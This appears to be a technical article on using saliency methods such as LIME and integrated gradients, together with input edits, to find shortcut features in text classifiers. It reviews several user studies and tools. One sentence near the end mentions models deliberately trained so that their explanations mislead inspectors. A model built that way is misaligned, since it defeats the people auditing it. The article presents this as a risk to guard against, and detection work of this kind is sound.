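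Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier could use the word to predict the label. Removing the message headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

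The held-out posts came from the same newsgroups and contained the same clues, so accuracy on them couldn't reveal the fault. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore collected 819 web pages on each subject as a second test. They compared the original classifier with one trained after they had removed many of the misleading words by hand:

| Classifier | Newsgroup posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
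| Trained without many misleading words | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who saw only the newsgroup results would choose the worse classifier. To find out whether explanations help, the researchers showed crowd workers the top six words from each classifier for six posts and asked which would do better in the real world. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. The explanations came either from LIME or from a greedy method that removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes. Each version had 100 workers, who were good at identifying the better classifier in every version but did better with LIME than with the greedy method.

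Workers also did better when an algorithm chose the posts so that their explanations together covered as many of the influential words as possible than when the posts were chosen at random. A developer learns little from reading more explanations that highlight the same word.

In another experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten workers each saw ten explanations, each listing ten words, and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers trained a new classifier for each worker without the marked words, then showed each new classifier to five more workers. A third round produced 250 classifiers. The three rounds took under 11 minutes of a person's time in total and removed about 200 words when the algorithm chose the posts. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers never saw those pages.

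These results are encouraging, but neither experiment had a comparison group that worked without explanations, for example using a list of the words most strongly associated with each label. The misleading words were also easy to recognise, since "Posting" obviously isn't evidence of atheism. The classifier's only input was which words a post contained, and LIME has the most theoretical support for classifiers of that kind.

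For BERT, the best evidence comes from planted shortcuts, which the gradient norm nearly always ranked at the top. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) tested a natural shortcut, the numeric ratings in IMDB reviews. In 100 reviews with a rating, a number was among the five highest-scoring tokens 64% of the time with plain gradients and 78% with integrated gradients, compared with 1.7% for random scores. The remaining cases aren't necessarily errors, because the classifier may not have relied on the rating in every review.

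### Testing the suspicion by editing texts

A high score suggests which words to test, and editing those words tests them directly. Suppose a developer suspects that a film-review classifier treats the name "eastwood" as a sign of a positive review. The check could go as follows:

1. Score about 20 reviews that contain the name, using two methods that work differently, such as the gradient norm and LIME. Include some reviews that the classifier got wrong.
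2. Write down a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, such as "replacing 'eastwood' with another actor's name lowers the logit for 'positive'".
3. Make that replacement and leave the rest of each review alone. As a control, make a second copy in which a different name changes instead.
4. Run the classifier on all the copies and record the changes in the logit and in the predicted label.
5. Repeat the test on a random sample of new reviews, with several replacement names.

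Suppose that, in a sample of 200 reviews, replacing "eastwood" lowers the logit by 0.9 on average and the control replacement lowers it by 0.1. If the difference between the two changes has a standard deviation of 2 across reviews, the average difference of 0.8 has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.14, so it is far too large to be due to chance. The classifier is therefore responding to "eastwood" in particular, not just to any change of name.

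In the scoring step, the inputs must contain the suspected signal, and the explanation must be for the class that the signal is thought to favour. This advice comes from *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), which used images, but the same reasoning applies to text.

The kind of edit can change the conclusion. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed the ratings from their 100 reviews, only 9% of the predictions changed. Reversing the ratings, so that a 1 became a 9, changed 34%, and setting them to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones changed 38%. In most reviews the rating agrees with the text, so removing it leaves enough evidence for the same label, just as a review that contains both "awful" and "terrible" is still negative without "awful". A replacement that contradicts the rest of the text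 is a stronger test. If the suspected word occurs twice, both occurrences need to change.

The editing test doesn't require importance scores. A developer who already suspects a word can start by editing it, and should do so even if the word ranks low, because every saliency method misses some words that matter. Scores are more useful for suggesting words the developer wouldn't have thought to test. With both edits and scores, someone who understands the task still has to decide whether an influential word is a shortcut or a good reason for the prediction.

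### Finding shortcuts nobody suspects

Ribeiro and colleagues also used photographs to test whether explanations help people find a fault they haven't been told about. They deliberately trained a bad classifier that labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture and a husky if there wasn't. They showed its predictions on ten photographs to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible clue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. The task was fairly easy because the ten photographs included a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, and the classifier got both wrong.

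Adebayo and colleagues ran a harder test, also on images. They added a signal to the training images of one class: a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier relied on the signal, they added it to images the classifier had assigned to other classes and checked that more than 85% were now assigned to the affected class. For comparison, they used normal classifiers that hardly responded to any of the signals.

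The next table shows how closely the saliency maps for images with a tag resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A value of 1 means the maps are identical.

| Images | Gradient, classifier uses tag | Gradient, classifier ignores tag | Integrated gradients, classifier uses tag | Integrated gradients, classifier ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
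| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The methods highlighted the tag nearly as much when the classifier ignored it as when the classifier used it. On the dog photographs, the gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal for the classifier that ignored the tag than for the one that used it. A highlight on a suspicious feature can therefore be a false alarm, which is another reason to check scores by editing the input. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

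A developer who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at images without one, where no map can highlight it. The maps for these images did differ between classifiers that used the tag and normal ones, but a developer usually has only one classifier and no fault-free copy to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For the faulty classifier, the median was 4 among people who saw no explanations and 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps. It was still 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad maps after being told about possible false signals. The only group that rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2, had been told about the signals and used TCAV, which measures the effect of a concept that the user names in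 advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and rates some methods more favourably. It is unclear how far either result applies to text. A suspicious word is easier to name than a blurred background, but text also has hidden signals, such as a review's length or word order.

### Pooling scores over many texts

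Developers can find unexpected patterns by combining the scores of many texts instead of reading the texts one by one. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) describes each text by its five highest-scoring tokens and their scores, then groups similar descriptions with k-means, a standard clustering procedure. The paper uses the L2 norm of the gradient for BERT because that method had worked well with planted shortcuts.

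They applied this to 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had labelled negative and divided them into five clusters. In four clusters, the top words were mostly ones like "terrible" and "boring". In the fifth they were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", which made it quick to spot that numeric ratings were involved. Of the 2,500 reviews, 245 contained a numeric rating. The fifth cluster included half of these, and 98% of the reviews in it had a rating. Clusters based on the words or on BERT's internal vectors, without saliency scores, reached a precision of at most 16%. Clusters based on integrated gradients also did poorly. Most of the missed reviews had at most one digit among their five top tokens.

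Other researchers had already found the rating shortcut by reading reviews, but the clustering procedure found it without any instruction to look for numbers. Ebert and colleagues found a less obvious shortcut in Wikipedia comments. More than 1% of the test comments were automatically generated and began with "redirect talk:", which the classifier apparently treated as strong evidence that a comment wasn't toxic. A classifier learns almost nothing about toxic language from such comments, and they inflate its test accuracy.

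Developers can also average the scores to get a list of words to test. Ebert and colleagues took the ten terms with the highest average scores in toxic comments and inserted them, one at a time, into 10,000 non-toxic comments. They also masked the terms in toxic comments. They repeated both tests with ten terms chosen by their statistical association with the toxic label, and again with a published list of words for identity groups.

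| Source of terms | Rise in toxicity probability after inserting | Fall after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Average saliency scores | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Association with the label | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| List of identity terms | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The saliency scores gave the best list, but counting words in the training data, which needs no saliency method, achieved much of the effect.

Clusters of top tokens ignore word order, position and text length, so developers can't use them to find rules that depend on those features. Pezeshkpour and colleagues try to extend the search by using the training data as well. For a given prediction, their method estimates which training texts influenced it most and scores the tokens in those texts. This can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in the text being explained. In one of their tests, the classifier compares two sentences and relies on how many words they share.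 In the test pairs, every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, so a high score on a shared word doesn't stand out. The influential training pairs also contain other words, so the pattern is easier to see when the shared words score high.

They also used pooled scores to look for unknown shortcuts in a classifier of offensive tweets, then masked the suspicious tokens. Masking "white" changed 33.3% of predictions, "you" 13.6% and "!" 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random token. "White" may sometimes be relevant in hateful tweets, but relying on exclamation marks is hard to defend.

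Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted shortcuts in film reviews by linking certain adjectives, first names or pronouns to a label. Nine graduate students then tried to find these shortcuts. They knew that some words were linked to a label but not which ones. They saw ten misclassified reviews for each method and could run the classifier on their own texts.

| Explanation | Accuracy in identifying the words | Average runs of the classifier | Average time |
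|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training texts | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 minutes |
| Influential training texts with token scores | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 minutes |

The study had only nine participants, so the gap between the last two methods is uncertain. But even people who knew a shortcut existed and could test their guesses missed more than half of the planted words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider choosing the texts the biggest difficulty, because the method works best when a developer already has difficult examples on which the shortcut causes errors.

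### Predicting the output on new text

Someone who gains a good understanding of a classifier from an explanation should be able to predict its output on other texts. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 trained undergraduates, using short film reviews and a table of personal data from which a classifier predicts income. In one version, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output on new examples. They then saw explanations of the original 16 and predicted again. In the other version, they predicted the classifier's output on an altered copy of an example.

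Participants never saw explanations for the examples they had to predict, so the explanations couldn't give away the answer. The researchers also balanced the examples that the classifier got right and wrong, so participants couldn't do well just by giving the correct label.

LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, from an average of 70.7%. On film reviews it raised accuracy by only 1.0 point, from 62.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8.6 to 10.6 points. The study therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit for text, but it found no evidence of one. Any benefit from practice would have raised the second result too. Of the two best methods for text, one compares a review with typical training examples and the other combines several kinds of explanation. Each improved accuracy by less than 4 points, and neither gain was statistically significant.

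A likely reason for the difference is that the income table has the same few columns for every person, so what LIME shows about one column applies to the next case, whereas the words that matter in one review may not occur in another. The scores also don't show how a word's effect depends on the words around it. The impossibility theorem gives a mathematical reason to doubt inferences from one input to others when they rely on complete and linear methods. Hase and Bansal did not test gradients or integrated gradients.

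They also found that participants' ratings of an explanation didn't predict how much it helped them predict the model's output on altered examples. A developer's sense that a ranking is informative is therefore only weak evidence that it is.

Recent studies often replace the human participants with a language model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) turned importance scores into written explanations and measured whether they helped a language model predict another model's answers to altered questions. Naming the most important sentence helped more than naming the most important tokens, and making the explanation more fluent helped very little. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanations, in which case the models' accuracy doesn't measure how useful an explanation is. These results don't establish what a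 human developer could predict.

### How people misread highlighted words

Even correct scores can mislead readers, because most tools display them as colours behind the words. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested how people read such colours in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They gave random scores to the words of 150 short review sentences and asked 50 crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each had been to the model. Because the scores were random, any systematic effect of a word's length or meaning on the ratings came from the readers.

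People's answers depended on the colour but also on things that should have had no influence, including the word's length, capital letters and sentiment, and the length of the sentence. They rated short words lower, and rated words higher in short sentences and when the sentiment was intense. Word length also affected the answers in a second study that used real integrated gradients scores. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports that the words next to the one a person is judging also influence the answers.

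These errors could hide the shortcuts that developers most need to see. A highlight on a digit or an exclamation mark is small, and the token expresses little sentiment, whereas "terrible" is long and emotional. Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length. A sorted list with numeric scores should also avoid that problem, though they didn't test one. Their participants were not developers, and developers may read highlights differently.

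Sarpong and Commey describe a more serious risk, that someone can deliberately train a model so that its explanations mislead. A harmless-looking ranking is therefore not enough to show that a classifier from an untrusted source is safe.

### Costs, settings and tools

The table compares the methods with the editing test. In the access column, "outputs" means that the developer only needs to run the classifier.

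| Method | Runs for one text | Access | Settings to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 forward, 1 backward | Gradients | L1 or L2 norm |
| Gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Gradients | Dot product, or norm of the products |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 of each | Gradients | Baseline, steps, completeness gap |
| Leave-one-out | 1 per token, plus 1 | Outputs | Deletion, or the replacement token |
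| LIME | 5,000 forward by default | Outputs | Number of copies, kernel width, replacement, word-splitting rule, random seed |
| Editing suspected words | 1 per edited copy, plus 1 | Outputs | Edits and controls, number of texts and how the developer chose them |

These settings follow a ten-item reporting checklist that Sarpong and Commey published in July 2026 and describe as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Under the checklist, authors should also report the model, the output explained and the unit that receives a score for every method. They should state whether they changed the scores before displaying them, for example by taking absolute values or hiding small ones. The other items cover the method's mathematical properties, its known weaknesses, and the results of randomisation, faithfulness and stability tests.

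A short report might read: "We scored each word piece by its effect on the 'positive' logit of a BERT model trained on IMDB, keeping the sign. We used integrated gradients with a [MASK] baseline and 300 steps, and the completeness gap was below 2%." Someone who claims to have found a shortcut should also report the results of the input edits, which support that claim more directly than a general faithfulness score.

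If two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend comparing these settings, starting with which output each method explains and which units it scores, and then checking whether more steps or samples change the scores.

Several tools compute the scores:

| Tool | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), originally the Language Interpretability Tool | A browser interface that shows token scores and lets users edit a text and run the model again |
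| Captum | A code library for models built with PyTorch, with gradient methods, integrated gradients and LIME |
| Inseq | A code library for scoring the inputs of models that generate text |
| ELIA | A web application that displays token scores and other analyses of a language model, with written explanations |

LIT fits the editing procedure best because it shows the scores and the predictions for the edited text in one place. Captum suits developers who want to score thousands of texts and pool the results, but they should raise its default number of LIME copies. Inseq is the natural choice for prompts.

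*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents ELIA, which is designed for people without specialist knowledge. ELIA uses Inseq to compute gradients, integrated gradients and the effect of hiding tokens in a 7-billion-parameter language model. A second model describes the heatmap in words. An automatic check compared 204 statements from these descriptions with the underlying data and confirmed 181 (89%), so users still need to look at the scores themselves.

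Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science students. The students answered nearly all the comprehension questions correctly, but they gave the token heatmap a median rating of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest in the study. The questions tested whether students understood the displays, not whether they could use them to find a fault in a model.
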